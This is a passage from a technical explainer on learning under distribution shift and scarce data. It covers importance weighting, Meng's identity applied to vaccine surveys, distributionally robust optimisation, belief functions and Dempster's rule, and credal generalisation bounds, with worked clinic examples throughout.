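Under label shift, the class frequencies change but the distribution of inputs within each class does not, so the right weight for an example of class $y$ is $q(y)/p(y)$. At the referral centre described earlier, 30% of patients have the disease, compared with 5% at A. A sick patient from A therefore gets a weight of 6 and a healthy one about 0.74.

The centre can work out that 30% of its patients are sick without using labels. At A, 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy have the symptom. If 31% of the centre's patients have it, then the share $s$ who are sick must satisfy $0.8s+0.1(1-s)=0.31$, which gives $s=0.3$. A classifier's positive predictions can replace the symptom in this calculation, provided they are more common among the sick than the healthy.

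If the model outputs probabilities, the centre doesn't need to retrain it either. It can instead multiply the model's predicted odds by 6/0.74, or about 8. For a patient with the symptom, this raises the probability of disease from 30% to 77%, as found earlier with Bayes' rule.

The calculation doesn't test whether the shift is a label shift. Suppose 20% of the healthy patients at the centre have the symptom, perhaps because other illnesses are common there. Then 38% of all patients have it, and the same equation puts the share of sick patients at 40% instead of 30%.

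### Meng's identity

So far the developer has known which variables drove the selection. In many data sets people select themselves, for reasons nobody recorded. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the resulting error. Take a population of $N$ people, of whom a fraction $s=n/N$ are in the sample. Let $G$ be any number attached to each person, such as 1 for supporting a candidate and 0 otherwise, or a fixed model's loss on that person. Let $R$ be 1 for people in the sample and 0 for everyone else. Then

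$$\bar G_{\text{sample}}-\bar G_{\text{population}}=\rho\times\sqrt{\frac{1-s}{s}}\times\sigma_G,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between $R$ and $G$ across the population and $\sigma_G$ is the standard deviation of $G$. The derivation is short. The sample mean is the population average of $R\,G$ divided by the average of $R$, so the error equals the covariance of $R$ and $G$ divided by $s$. Writing the covariance as $\rho\,\sigma_G\sqrt{s(1-s)}$ gives the formula. It assumes nothing except that the recorded values are correct.

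Random sampling keeps $\rho$, the correlation between whether people are sampled and how they answer, down to about $1/\sqrt N$ in a population of $N$ people, which is 0.00007 for 230 million American voters. Self-selection does not keep $\rho$ that small. If $\rho$ is fixed, a sample covering a fraction $s$ of the population is worth about $s/((1-s)\rho^2)$ randomly sampled answers, whatever the population's size.

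Meng imagines pooling the polls before the 2016 US presidential election into one sample of 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people. From a large election survey, he estimated a correlation $\rho$ of about −0.005 for reporting a plan to vote for Donald Trump. At that correlation, the 2.3 million answers are about as accurate as 400 answers from a random sample. In a tied race, a correlation of this size would arise if 0.95% of Trump's supporters and 1.05% of everyone else answered. The pooled sample would then put Trump at 47.5%, with a nominal margin of error below 0.1 percentage points.

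Weighting replaces $\rho$ with the correlation between $G$ and the weighted inclusion $wR$, which is smaller if the weights are good. It also replaces $1-s$ under the square root with the larger $1-s+\mathrm{CV}^2$. With weights as uneven as A's and a small sampled fraction, this second change multiplies the error by 1.67, so weighting reduces the error only if it cuts the correlation by more than 40%.

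### Vaccine surveys

Such errors can rarely be measured, but Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) were able to do so in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*. They compared three online surveys with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's published counts of adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine.

| Survey | Responses per wave | Main weighting variables | Error, mid-May 2021 |
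|---|---|---|---|
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 | Age, gender, race, education, region, income | 4 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 | Age, sex, race, education, state | 14 points |
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 | Age, gender, state | 17 points |

In April 2021 a week of the Facebook survey was worth fewer than 10 random answers.

The Facebook survey's error came partly from not weighting by education. People with no more than a high-school education made up 39% of adults but only 21% of the weighted sample, and they were less likely to be vaccinated. But the Household Pulse did weight by education and race, and its estimate was still more than ten points too high. Among people of the same age, race and education, those who answered were apparently more likely to be vaccinated than those who didn't. (Some may also have answered inaccurately.) This means $P(y\mid x)$ differed between the sample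 and the population, so no weights based on $x$ could have fixed the estimate. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political partisanship and rural residence, which neither large survey used in its weights, contributed to the difference.

Recruitment mattered more than the choice of weights. Axios–Ipsos recruited its panel by post and gave tablets and internet access to members who lacked them. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one of its March waves by age and gender only, its estimate of vaccine uptake was 2 percentage points too high, while Facebook's was 11 points too high at the time.

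Using a small sample does not by itself prevent bias. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (2025) compared 34 German surveys with the official vaccination rate and found that 29 missed it by more than chance would explain. The median error across all 34 was 9.8 percentage points. One American panel later began weighting its answers to match the official vaccination rate. This necessarily removes the error on that question, but it requires already knowing the rate.

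### Weights in large neural networks

Even correct weights change the trained model only if it has to accept more error on some examples to reduce error on others. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, give the example of a straight line fitted to curved data. The line can't fit all the data, and the weights determine where the errors fall. A large neural network can fit every training example, so it doesn't have to make this trade-off.

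Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, weighting the two classes at ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images a network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weights had no visible effect. Networks trained with different weights classified 82% of test images the same way, close to the 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting point. The effect still disappeared when 5% of the training labels were deliberately wrong.

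The reason lies in the usual loss function. In a linear classifier, an example on the correct side of the boundary with margin $m$ adds roughly $e^{-m}$ to the loss. A weight of 5 changes this to $5e^{-m}=e^{-(m-1.6)}$, which is the same as moving the example 1.6 units closer to the boundary. Once the classifier gets every training example right, training keeps lowering the loss by scaling up all the margins, and the fixed shift of 1.6 units becomes negligible. The boundary approaches the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes, which depends only on where the examples are. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved results of this kind for linear models and some neural networks.

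This matters less in short training runs. Developers typically fine-tune the language model BERT for three or four passes, and Byrd and Lipton found that the effect of extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle. An L2 penalty, which discourages large network parameters and so keeps the margins from growing, restored part of the effect. But the result then depended on the penalty's strength as well as the weights, and there is no obvious rule for choosing that strength. Discarding examples from the common class did work, because it changes which examples the network trains on. Clinic A could balance its age groups this way, but it would have to discard the data from 160 of its 180 young patients.

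Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, changed the loss instead. If a well-fitted example with margin $m$ adds $1/m$ to the loss rather than $e^{-m}$, a weight of 5 has the same effect as dividing the margin by 5, which still matters however large the margin becomes. They proved that, for linear classifiers under a form of label shift, the usual loss leaves an error rate of at least 1/8 whatever the weights, while with their loss the error rate approaches zero as the sample grows. The weight in their theorem is roughly the cube of the class imbalance, so a class outnumbered 9 to 1 gets a weight of about 729 instead of 9. On two image data sets, networks trained with the new loss were up to 9 percentage points more accurate than those trained with the reweighted standard loss.

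In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) studied a broad family of methods that keep adjusting the weights on training examples during training. They proved that sufficiently large models trained this way end up close to models trained without reweighting. This remains true with regularisation that is too weak to lower training accuracy much.

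### Distributionally robust optimisation

All of these weights require some knowledge of $Q$. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) instead assumes only that $Q$ belongs to some set $\mathcal U$ of distributions, and minimises the worst risk over that set:

$$\min_f\ \max_{Q'\in\mathcal U}\ R_{Q'}(f).$$

(If $\mathcal U$ is closed and convex, it is a credal set.)

In the group version, $\mathcal U$ contains every mixture of some known groups. A mixture's risk is an average of the group risks, so it is highest when the mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest risk. The method therefore minimises the largest group risk. Suppose clinic A can choose between its current model and another that does better on old patients but worse on young ones.

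| Model | Young | Old | Clinic A | Clinic B | Worst mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 2% | 20% | 3.8% | 11% | 20% |
| Alternative | 8% | 12% | 8.4% | 10% | 12% |

Group DRO picks the alternative. This gains B one point, costs A 4.6 points, and would cost a clinic with only young patients 6.

When nobody has recorded the groups, the set can contain every reweighting of the training examples in which no weight exceeds $1/\delta$. The worst case then puts all the weight on the fraction $\delta$ of examples with the highest loss (Wang, Faza and colleagues, 2026, *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*). With $\delta=0.5$ and batches of 128 examples, the network learns only from the 64 with the highest loss. These may come from a neglected minority, but they may also be mislabelled.

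Group DRO, the method behind the gain on toxic comments in WILDS, has the same problem with large networks. Once a network fits every training example, the training loss is close to zero in every group, so there is no worst group to favour, even if the groups' error rates on new cases differ widely. As Wang, Chatterji and colleagues report, Sagawa and colleagues found in 2019 that the method needs regularisation to be effective.

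The set $\mathcal U$ also has to be the right size. If it is too small, it leaves out the real deployment population. If it is so large that it contains two populations with opposite labels for every patient, no model can guarantee an error rate below the 50% that random guessing achieves.

### Robust satisficing

In *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) worked out this trade-off for finite samples and compared DRO with a newer method, robust satisficing. They measured shift by the Wasserstein distance $D$, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn $P$ into $Q$. If every patient's blood value rises by 2 units and nothing else changes, $D$ is 2.

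DRO protects against every distribution within a chosen radius $r$ of the training sample. Robust satisficing has no radius. The developer chooses a tolerance $\varepsilon$, which is how much extra loss on the training data is acceptable, and adds it to the lowest achievable training loss to get a target $\tau$. The method then looks for the model with the smallest $k$ such that, for every distribution $Q'$,

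$$R_{Q'}(f)\le\tau+k\,D(Q',\hat P),$$

where $\hat P$ is the training sample. The loss may exceed the target, but only in proportion to the size of the shift.

Let $L$ be the most that the loss can change when the data move by one unit. Li and colleagues bound how much worse each method does under $Q$ than the best possible model. All three bounds include a sampling error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ and the difference between the lowest achievable risks under $P$ and $Q$. The remaining terms are:

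- plain training: $L\,D$
- DRO: $L\max(D-r,0)$ plus a penalty that grows with $r$
- robust satisficing: $k\,D+\varepsilon$, with $k$ at most $L$

DRO reduces the distance that counts in the bound, while robust satisficing reduces the harm per unit of distance. Earlier bounds for DRO only got worse as the radius $r$ grew, so they could not show any benefit from increasing it. The new bound doesn't guarantee a benefit either, because the penalty can be as large as $L\,r$, which cancels the gain.

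One of their examples compares plain training, distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) and robust satisficing. The loss is $|1-xz|$, the developer chooses $x$ between 0 and 1, and $z$ is always 1 in the training data. Plain training and DRO with a radius of 0.5 both pick $x=1$, which gives a training loss of 0. Robust satisficing with a tolerance of 0.6 picks $x=0.4$, which gives a training loss of 0.6. If $z$ turns out to be 4 in deployment, the loss rises to 3 for plain training and DRO but stays at 0.6 for robust satisficing. If $z$ stays at 1, robust satisficing still has a loss of 0.6, while the other two have none.

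Developers have no principled way to choose $r$ or $\varepsilon$ from the training data alone, so Li and colleagues compared the methods when the developer has some outside information about the shift. If the developer knows the shift's size but not its direction, the bounds favour DRO, since the developer can set the radius to that size. If the developer knows the direction but greatly underestimates the size, the bounds favour robust satisficing.

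Simulations of stock-ordering problems mostly agreed. In one, a seller orders two products knowing only how large the shift in demand will be. DRO generally did better than robust satisficing, which did worse overall than plain training. In another, ten shops face a rise in demand whose direction they know. When they greatly underestimated the rise, robust satisficing had the lowest costs. When they overestimated it and early stock was cheap, DRO led them to order far too much and did substantially worse than plain training. When early stock was expensive, robust satisficing led them to over-order instead, and could cost more than plain training.

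## How do belief functions and sets of probabilities express a lack of data?

Distributionally robust optimisation uses a set of distributions to choose a model, but such a set can also serve as a prediction. A model can give a patient's probability of disease as a range, such as 18% to 27%, instead of a single figure of 23%. The range narrows as the number of cases behind it grows. Denœux (2026), in *Quantification of Prediction Uncertainty using Random Fuzzy Sets*, argues that when the sample is small or poor, a single distribution may give "a false impression of precision".

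### Random sets and belief functions

*Random-Set Neural Networks* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2023) introduces random sets with the example of a die whose faces 1 and 2 are covered. An observer can read a roll of 3, 4, 5 or 6 as usual, but otherwise learns only that the result was 1 or 2. Each observation is therefore a set of numbers, such as {3} or {1, 2}, and a random variable whose values are sets is called a random set.

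A mass function $m$ records the probability of each observed set. For a fair die, $m(\{1,2\})=1/3$, and each of the visible faces has mass 1/6. The third on {1, 2} stays undivided because the observations can't show how it splits. Two numbers, belief and plausibility, then bracket the probability of any event $A$:

$$\mathrm{Bel}(A)=\sum_{B\subseteq A}m(B),\qquad \mathrm{Pl}(A)=\sum_{B\cap A\neq\emptyset}m(B).$$

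The belief in $A$ is the total mass of the sets that guarantee $A$, and its plausibility is the total mass of the sets that are compatible with $A$. If $A$ is rolling an even number, the observations {4} and {6} guarantee it and {1, 2} is compatible with it, so the belief is 1/3 and the plausibility is 2/3. Someone who knew that the die was fair would say 1/2, but the observations alone don't establish that.

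The probability distributions that lie between belief and plausibility for every event form a credal set. Here it contains a distribution for every way of dividing the third between faces 1 and 2. If all the mass is on single outcomes, belief equals plausibility and the result is an ordinary probability distribution. Under total ignorance, all the mass is on the full set of outcomes, so every event that is neither impossible nor certain has belief 0 and plausibility 1.

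The traditional way to express ignorance is to make all outcomes equally likely. Denœux (2021), in *Uncertainty Analysis using Belief Functions*, objects that the probabilities then depend on how someone lists the outcomes. A doctor who knows nothing might give "flu" and "something else" a probability of 1/2 each. Splitting "something else" into two diseases lowers flu to 1/3, although the doctor has learned nothing about flu. A belief function that puts all its mass on the full set of outcomes gives flu a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1 under either list.

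### A worked example with three classes

Suppose a classifier's evidence about one case gives mass 0.5 to {c1}, 0.1 to {c3} and 0.4 to {c1, c2}. The 0.4 is evidence that the answer is c1 or c2, but it does not favour either.

| Class | Belief | Plausibility | Pignistic probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| c2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| c3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The credal set contains the distributions $(0.5+t,\ 0.4-t,\ 0.1)$ for $t$ between 0 and 0.4. The probability of c3 is exact because no undivided mass involves it.

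The last column reduces the set to one distribution. The pignistic probability, which Philippe Smets proposed for making decisions, shares each mass equally among the members of its set:

$$\mathrm{BetP}(c)=\sum_{A\ni c}\frac{m(A)}{|A|}.$$

For c1 this gives 0.5 + 0.4/2 = 0.7. The resulting distribution is the midpoint of the credal set, at $t=0.2$.

This step discards information. Suppose c2 is a dangerous disease that a doctor should treat if its probability exceeds 30%. The pignistic probability of 20% implies no treatment. The interval from 0 to 40% shows that the evidence doesn't settle the matter, so another test may be worthwhile. (Random-set networks learn to output masses of this kind.)

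### The imprecise Dirichlet model

In practice, masses and intervals have to come from data. To estimate the frequencies of several categories, a Bayesian starts with a prior distribution over them, often a Dirichlet distribution. A Dirichlet prior acts like $s$ imaginary observations, of which a share $t$ fall in the category of interest. After $n$ real observations, $a$ of them in that category, the probability that the next observation will fall in it is $(a+st)/(n+s)$. When $n$ is small, this probability depends heavily on $t$.

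Peter Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model, from 1996, fixes $s$ but uses every possible $t$ at once. The lowest and highest answers are

$$\frac{a}{n+s}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{a+s}{n+s}.$$

Suppose clinic A tests its model on 20 old patients and finds 4 errors. With $s=2$, the probability of an error on the next old patient is between 4/22 and 6/22, or 18% to 27%. With 40 errors in 200 patients, it is between 19.8% and 20.8%. With no data, it is between 0 and 100%.

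Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, points out that a symmetric prior over two categories gives each category a 50% probability for the next observation, both before any data and after 100 observations of each kind. Walley's model gives a range of 0 to 100% before any data and 49.5% to 50.5% after those observations.

Walley's *Inferences from Multinomial Data* is mainly about problems where nobody knows the possible categories in advance, such as drawing coloured marbles from a bag. If one of the first six marbles is red, a uniform prior makes the probability of red on the next draw 2/8 when the categories are "red" and "other", and 2/10 when they are four named colours. Walley's model gives a range of 1/8 to 3/8 for either list.

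The number $s$ is still a choice. Walley suggested 1 or 2, according to *Direct Nonparametric Predictive Inference Classification Trees* (2021). With $s=1$, the interval for the old patients shrinks to 19–24%. The model becomes overconfident as $s$ approaches zero and learns nothing as $s$ grows without limit.

Walley's interval, 18% to 27% for 4 errors in 20, also differs from a confidence interval, though the two are easy to confuse. It bounds the probability of an error on the next case, averaged over the possible true error rates, and shows only how much that average depends on the prior. The usual 95% confidence interval for the same data is much wider, at 6% to 44%. If the true rate is 20%, Walley's interval contains it in about 42% of samples of 20 and only about 14% of samples of 200, because its width shrinks like $1/n$ while the sampling error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. *Valid and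 efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, I. First results* (2022) makes the general point that lower and upper probabilities have no frequency meaning unless an extra condition connects them to the world.

### Likelihood-based belief functions

Another method needs neither a prior nor a value for $s$. It takes the likelihood of each possible error rate $\theta$, which is the probability of the observed data if that rate were true, and divides it by the highest likelihood of any rate. The result is the plausibility of $\theta$:

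$$\mathrm{pl}(\theta)=\frac{\theta^4(1-\theta)^{16}}{0.2^4\times0.8^{16}}\quad\text{for 4 errors in 20.}$$

An error rate of 20% has plausibility 1, 10% has 0.41 and 30% has 0.60. The plausibility of a range is the highest plausibility of any rate in it, and the belief in a range is 1 minus the plausibility of everything outside it. The belief that the rate is between 10% and 30% is therefore 0.40. With 40 errors in 200, it is 0.99.

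Cuzzolin (2026), in *Statistical inference with belief functions*, reports that three requirements lead to this construction. The belief function must depend only on the likelihood, give the usual Bayesian result when combined with a prior, and otherwise commit to as little as possible. Cuzzolin objects that the method produces only belief functions whose sets are nested inside one another, so it can't express evidence that supports several different conclusions.

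### The naive credal classifier

Marco Zaffalon's naive credal classifier applies Walley's model to classification. An ordinary naive Bayes classifier assumes that the features are independent within each class, estimates their probabilities from counts, and returns the most probable class. The credal version uses all of Walley's priors and drops a class only if some other class is more probable under every one of them, so it may return several classes.

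Suppose the classifier uses a single symptom, which 5 ill and 2 healthy patients in the training data had, and $s=2$. For a new patient with the symptom, the odds of illness are between 5/(2+2) = 1.25 and (5+2)/2 = 3.5. These odds all exceed 1, so the classifier returns "ill". If only 3 ill patients had the symptom, the odds would be between 0.75 and 2.5, and the classifier would return both classes.

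Missing values can widen the range in the same way. Suppose the records of two more healthy patients don't show whether they had the symptom. If the developer knows nothing about why the entries are missing, both patients might have had it, and the lower odds in the first example fall to 5/(2+2+2) = 0.83. The classifier then returns both classes. If it ignored the missing entries, it would still return "ill", but this could be misleading if, for example, nurses were less careful about recording the symptom in patients who seemed well.

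This caution can be excessive. If a patient has even one symptom that no ill patient in the training data had, the lower odds of illness fall to zero, however strongly the other symptoms suggest illness. The independence assumption is a separate weakness. *A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making* (2022) mentions a tree-augmented version by Corani and de Campos that allows some dependence between features.

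### Dempster's rule of combination

Belief functions can also combine evidence from several sources. Denœux illustrates this with a murder and three suspects: Peter, John and Mary. A witness saw a man, but has a 20% chance of having been drunk, in which case the testimony means nothing. This gives mass 0.8 to {Peter, John} and 0.2 to all three. A blond hair points to John or Mary, but only if someone had cleaned the room before the crime, which has a 60% chance. This gives mass 0.6 to {John, Mary} and 0.4 to all three.

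If the two sources are independent, both are good with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, in which case the murderer must be John. The other masses are 0.32 on {Peter, John}, 0.12 on {John, Mary} and 0.08 on all three. John has belief 0.48 and plausibility 1.

If only Mary is blond, the two clues contradict each other whenever both are good. Dempster's rule removes that case and divides the remaining masses by 0.52. Mary's belief is then 0.12/0.52, or 0.23. In general,

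$$(m_1\oplus m_2)(A)=\frac{1}{1-\kappa}\sum_{B\cap C=A}m_1(B)\,m_2(C),\qquad \kappa=\sum_{B\cap C=\emptyset}m_1(B)\,m_2(C),$$

where $\kappa$ is the degree of conflict. Bayesian conditioning is a special case.

The independence assumption in Dempster's rule matters a great deal when data are scarce. Suppose two models each give mass 0.6 to "ill" and leave 0.4 undivided. Dempster's rule raises the belief in illness to 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. If both models learned from the same 200 patients, they may share the same mistake, and the increase is unjustified.

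### Zadeh's counterexample

*Zadeh Example* works through a famous objection to Dempster's rule that Lotfi Zadeh published in 1984. One doctor gives a patient a 99% probability of meningitis and 1% of a brain tumour. Another gives 99% to concussion and 1% to a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, and its combined mass is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the other 0.9999 as conflict, which makes the tumour certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely. The result would be the same if each doctor had given the tumour a probability of one in a million.

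Rolf Haenni replied in 2005 that the fault lies in how Zadeh modelled the situation. Each doctor gave a different disease a probability of exactly zero, so if both are fully reliable, the tumour is the only diagnosis left. If each doctor instead has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being unreliable, and an unreliable doctor's diagnosis provides no information, Dempster's rule gives the tumour a belief of about 6%, and meningitis and concussion about 47% each. If the chance of being unreliable is 5%, the belief in the tumour falls to about 1%.

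Critics of the rule don't accept this. *DSmT* objects that Haenni solved a modified problem and left the original one open. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* adds that nobody has a principled threshold for deciding when the conflict is too high to trust the result. Even so, a conflict of 0.9999 is strong evidence against the assumption in Dempster's rule that neither doctor is wrong.

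Other rules treat the conflict differently.

| Rule | Mass on tumour | Where the other 0.9999 goes |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 1 | Removed by rescaling |
| Smets | 0.0001 | The empty set, as a sign that the true disease may not be on the list |
| Yager | 0.0001 | All three diseases together |
| Dubois–Prade | 0.0001 | Mostly "meningitis or concussion" (0.9801) |

The disjunctive rule, which assumes only that at least one source is reliable, gives the same result as the Dubois–Prade rule here. It is cautious, but its conclusions become vaguer as sources are added. Cuzzolin (2024), in *Reasoning with random sets*, considers the choice of rule unsettled because the right choice depends on how reliable and independent the sources are, which users can rarely find out.

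### The dispute with Bayesians

Bayesians object that ordinary probability can already express a lack of data, through a distribution over the unknown error rate. With a uniform prior, 4 errors in 20 give an average error rate of 23% with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, while 40 errors in 200 reduce the standard deviation to 3 points. A hierarchical model also puts a prior on the prior.

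This objection is largely correct. In *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue that machine learning should adopt sets of probabilities and random sets, but they concede that hierarchical models can represent epistemic uncertainty. They reply that such models require a great deal of computation in large problems and that someone must still choose the priors. Walley's marble example shows why that choice matters in small samples. But the imprecise Dirichlet model is a collection of Bayesian models, and a Bayesian could report the same range as a check on the prior.

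An older argument for single probabilities is based on betting. If someone will buy or sell any bet at a stated price, and those prices break the rules of probability, an opponent can combine bets so that the person loses whatever happens. Walley responds by allowing two prices. The lower probability is the most a person would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the event occurs, and the upper probability is the least they would sell it for. For an error on the next old patient, these are 18 and 27 cents, and the person need not bet at prices between them.

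Glenn Shafer, who developed belief functions from Arthur Dempster's work, interprets them differently. In ordinary probability, chance determines the outcome, while in the murder example it determines what the evidence means. Cuzzolin also reports a betting interpretation by Dubucs and Shafer, in which a degree of belief is a judgement that no strategy for exploiting bets at the corresponding odds will multiply the money it risks by a large factor.

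Sets of probabilities can also become less precise after new evidence. Suppose each of two coin tosses has a 50% chance of heads, but the second may depend on the first in some unknown way. Before the first toss, the probability of heads on the second is exactly 50%. After the first toss, whether it lands heads or tails, that probability could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, since the tosses might always match or always differ. An observer therefore knows in advance that seeing the first toss will widen the interval.

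Defenders answer that the ignorance was there from the start but didn't affect the 50% until someone needed to know how the tosses were related. This explains why the range widens, but it is still awkward that a cautious person may prefer not to look at the evidence.

Belief functions don't always behave this way, because Dempster's rule updates them differently. In the three-class example, if a test rules out c1, updating every distribution in the credal set widens the range of probabilities for c2 from 0–40% to 0–80%. Dempster's rule instead moves the whole mass of 0.4 from {c1, c2} to c2, which gives c2 exactly 80%. Denœux regards the credal set of a belief function as "purely formal" and denies that the theory is about imprecise probabilities, but Cuzzolin and colleagues use the size of the credal set to measure epistemic uncertainty. These readings can give very different answers from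 the same masses, so a developer has to decide which one applies.

Scoring is a more practical difficulty, and none of the answers about the meaning of belief functions solves it. A forecaster who gives a single probability $p$ can receive a penalty of $(1-p)^2$ if the event happens and $p^2$ if it doesn't. Forecasters then minimise their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane showed in 2012 that no single-number score rewards honesty in this way for lower and upper probabilities. An interval from 0 to 100% is never wrong, so a score must also penalise width, and someone has to choose how heavily. Scoring the pignistic probability avoids this choice but ignores the interval.

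### Intervals from the wrong population

All of these intervals reflect how much data there is, but not where it came from. Bernard lists as one of the model's assumptions that past and future observations are random samples from the same population. Suppose clinic A tests its screening model on 20,000 of its own patients and finds 760 errors. With $s=2$, Walley's interval runs from 3.80% to 3.81%. If the error rate at clinic B is 11%, this interval is wrong for B, and testing more of A's patients would only narrow it around A's error rate. The likelihood-based belief function has the same problem.

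To avoid this, the developer must model the bias itself. Suppose the developer knows the error rates for young and old patients, 2% and 20%, but knows only that between 40% and 60% of B's patients are old. The possible error rates at B then run from 9.2% to 12.8%. This interval contains the true rate, and only information about B can narrow it. It does assume that the two age groups have the same error rates at both clinics. (Learning bounds over credal sets start from a similar set of possible data sources.)

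If the developer can't say how the populations differ, they can more crudely doubt the data as a whole. If there is a 90% chance that A's error rate applies at B, and nothing is known about B's error rate otherwise, the interval for B's error rate is 3.4% to 13.4%, however many patients A tests. Cuzzolin notes that Denœux has extended the likelihood method to observations that are only partly relevant to the population of interest.

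The doubt has to apply to the data source, not separately to each record. If ten records each have a 20% chance of being relevant and all point to the same conclusion, Dempster's rule gives that conclusion a belief of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. That is reasonable if each record's relevance is independent of the others'. But if all ten come from clinic A, they are probably relevant or irrelevant together, and the belief should stay near 20%.

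## What do generalisation bounds look like when the data source is known only to lie in a set?

A developer with data from several hospitals may want a guarantee for another hospital that resembles them. One approach is to build a credal set from the known hospitals, assume that the new one belongs to it, and prove a bound that holds for every member. Such a bound normally has a sampling term, which shrinks with more examples, and a term for the size of the set, which doesn't. The main attempt so far is the credal learning theory of Caprio and colleagues. The first of its three main theorems is correct, but in the paper's own tests it improves on the classical bound by at most 3%. The other two contain errors.

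### From several training sets to a credal set

Caprio and colleagues start from several training sets, each with its own distribution, and use them to build a credal set $\mathcal P$. They propose several methods, including these four:

- Fit a distribution to each training set and allow every mixture of the fitted distributions.
- Do the same, but first let some fraction of each fitted distribution be replaced by anything at all, in case the fit is poor.
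- Find the highest probability that any fitted distribution gives to each outcome, rescale these figures so that the largest is 1, and allow every distribution that stays below them.
- Take lower limits on the probabilities directly from the observed frequencies.

The choice of method greatly affects how wide the set is. In one of the paper's examples, with three possible outcomes and four training sets, the fitted distributions give the second outcome a probability between 0.1 and 0.8. The second method widens this range slightly, to between 0.08 and 0.82. The third sets ceilings of 0.5, 1 and 0.75 for the three outcomes, which allows the second outcome any probability from 0 to 1.

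The fourth method can fail completely because it sets a lower limit on each observed value's probability, equal to the value's smallest non-zero frequency in any training set. In the paper's example, one training set consists of three 4s, three 5s and three 6s, and another of six 5s and two 6s. The value 4 must have a probability of at least 1/3, which excludes the second training set's own frequencies. With continuous measurements, two training sets normally share no values, so the lower limits add up to 2 and no probability distribution can satisfy them.

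Whatever the method, the theory assumes that the new source lies in the set. Caprio and colleagues list this as a limitation and leave a guarantee of it to future work. A simple case shows how many sources such a guarantee might need. Suppose that clinics are random draws from a large population, and that the set allows any share of old patients between the lowest and the highest seen so far. After three clinics, the next one has a 50% chance of falling outside that range. After nine, the chance is 20%, and after 39 it is 5%. This is again a small-sample problem, but the sample is of clinics, so collecting more patients from the same three clinics doesn't solve it.

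### A finite class with a perfect model

Once the set exists, the developer collects $n$ fresh labelled examples from the new source $P$ and picks the model $\hat f$ with the lowest empirical risk on them. The earlier training sets are not used again. The theorems therefore apply to a model fitted to data from the new hospital, not to an old model reused there.

Theorem 4.1 assumes a finite class that contains a perfect model for $P$. The classical proof applies the union bound to every model in the class, but only the bad ones matter, meaning those whose risk under $P$ exceeds the permitted error $\varepsilon$. Nobody knows which those are, because nobody knows $P$. With a credal set, the developer can at least count the models that are bad under some distribution in the set. Call their number $b$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

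$$R_P(\hat f)\le\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{\ln b+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

(Since $b$ depends on $\varepsilon$, the developer has to find a value that satisfies the equation.)

Counting the bad models only requires checking the extreme points of the set, which are the distributions that aren't mixtures of others in the set. A mixture's risk is an average of the risks under its components, so a model that is bad under a mixture must be bad under at least one component.

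Caprio and colleagues tested the bound on synthetic data with 100 models and 95% confidence. They used three normal distributions as sources, each with a standard deviation of 1, and repeated the test with the sources much closer together.

| Examples | Classical bound | Credal bound, sources centred at −5, 0 and 5 | Credal bound, sources centred at −0.1, 0 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.760 | 0.745 | 0.738 |
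| 100 | 0.0760 | 0.0756 | 0.0755 |
| 500 | 0.0152 | 0.0152 | 0.0151 |

Both credal sets lower the bound only slightly, by less than one additional example would. One more example would lower the classical bound from 0.760 to 0.691 in the first row and from 0.0760 to 0.0753 in the second.

This is because the bound depends on the number of models only through its logarithm. With the widely spaced sources, 86 of the 100 models counted as bad at $n=10$ and 96 at $n=100$. Halving the bound at $n=100$ would require about 98 of the 100 models to be good under every distribution in the set, and almost any model would then be a good choice.

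### Carrying the model to another source

A corollary covers use at a different source $Q$ from the same set. If $\eta$ is the set's diameter, the largest total variation distance between any two of its members, then with the same confidence

$$R_Q(\hat f)\le\varepsilon+\eta.$$

This is the total variation bound with the set's diameter, the largest distance between any two distributions in it, in place of the actual distance from $P$ to $Q$, and it has the same weakness. For the normals centred at −5, 0 and 5, the diameter is 0.999999, so the bound is vacuous however many examples the developer collects. For the closely spaced normals, the diameter is 0.08 and the bound is about 16% with 100 examples. If the set contains every age mix between clinic A's and clinic B's, the diameter is 0.4, the distance between the two clinics. A model guaranteed to be wrong at most 7.6% of the time at B is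 then only guaranteed to be wrong at most 47.6% of the time at A.

When the set consists of mixtures of known sources, testing on each source gives a bound that does not depend on the set's diameter. Suppose a finished model makes no errors on 300 fresh test examples from each of three sources. With 95% confidence, its error rate is below 1.4% on all three sources and therefore on every mixture of them, however different the sources are. This requires labelled data from every source, as does building the set.

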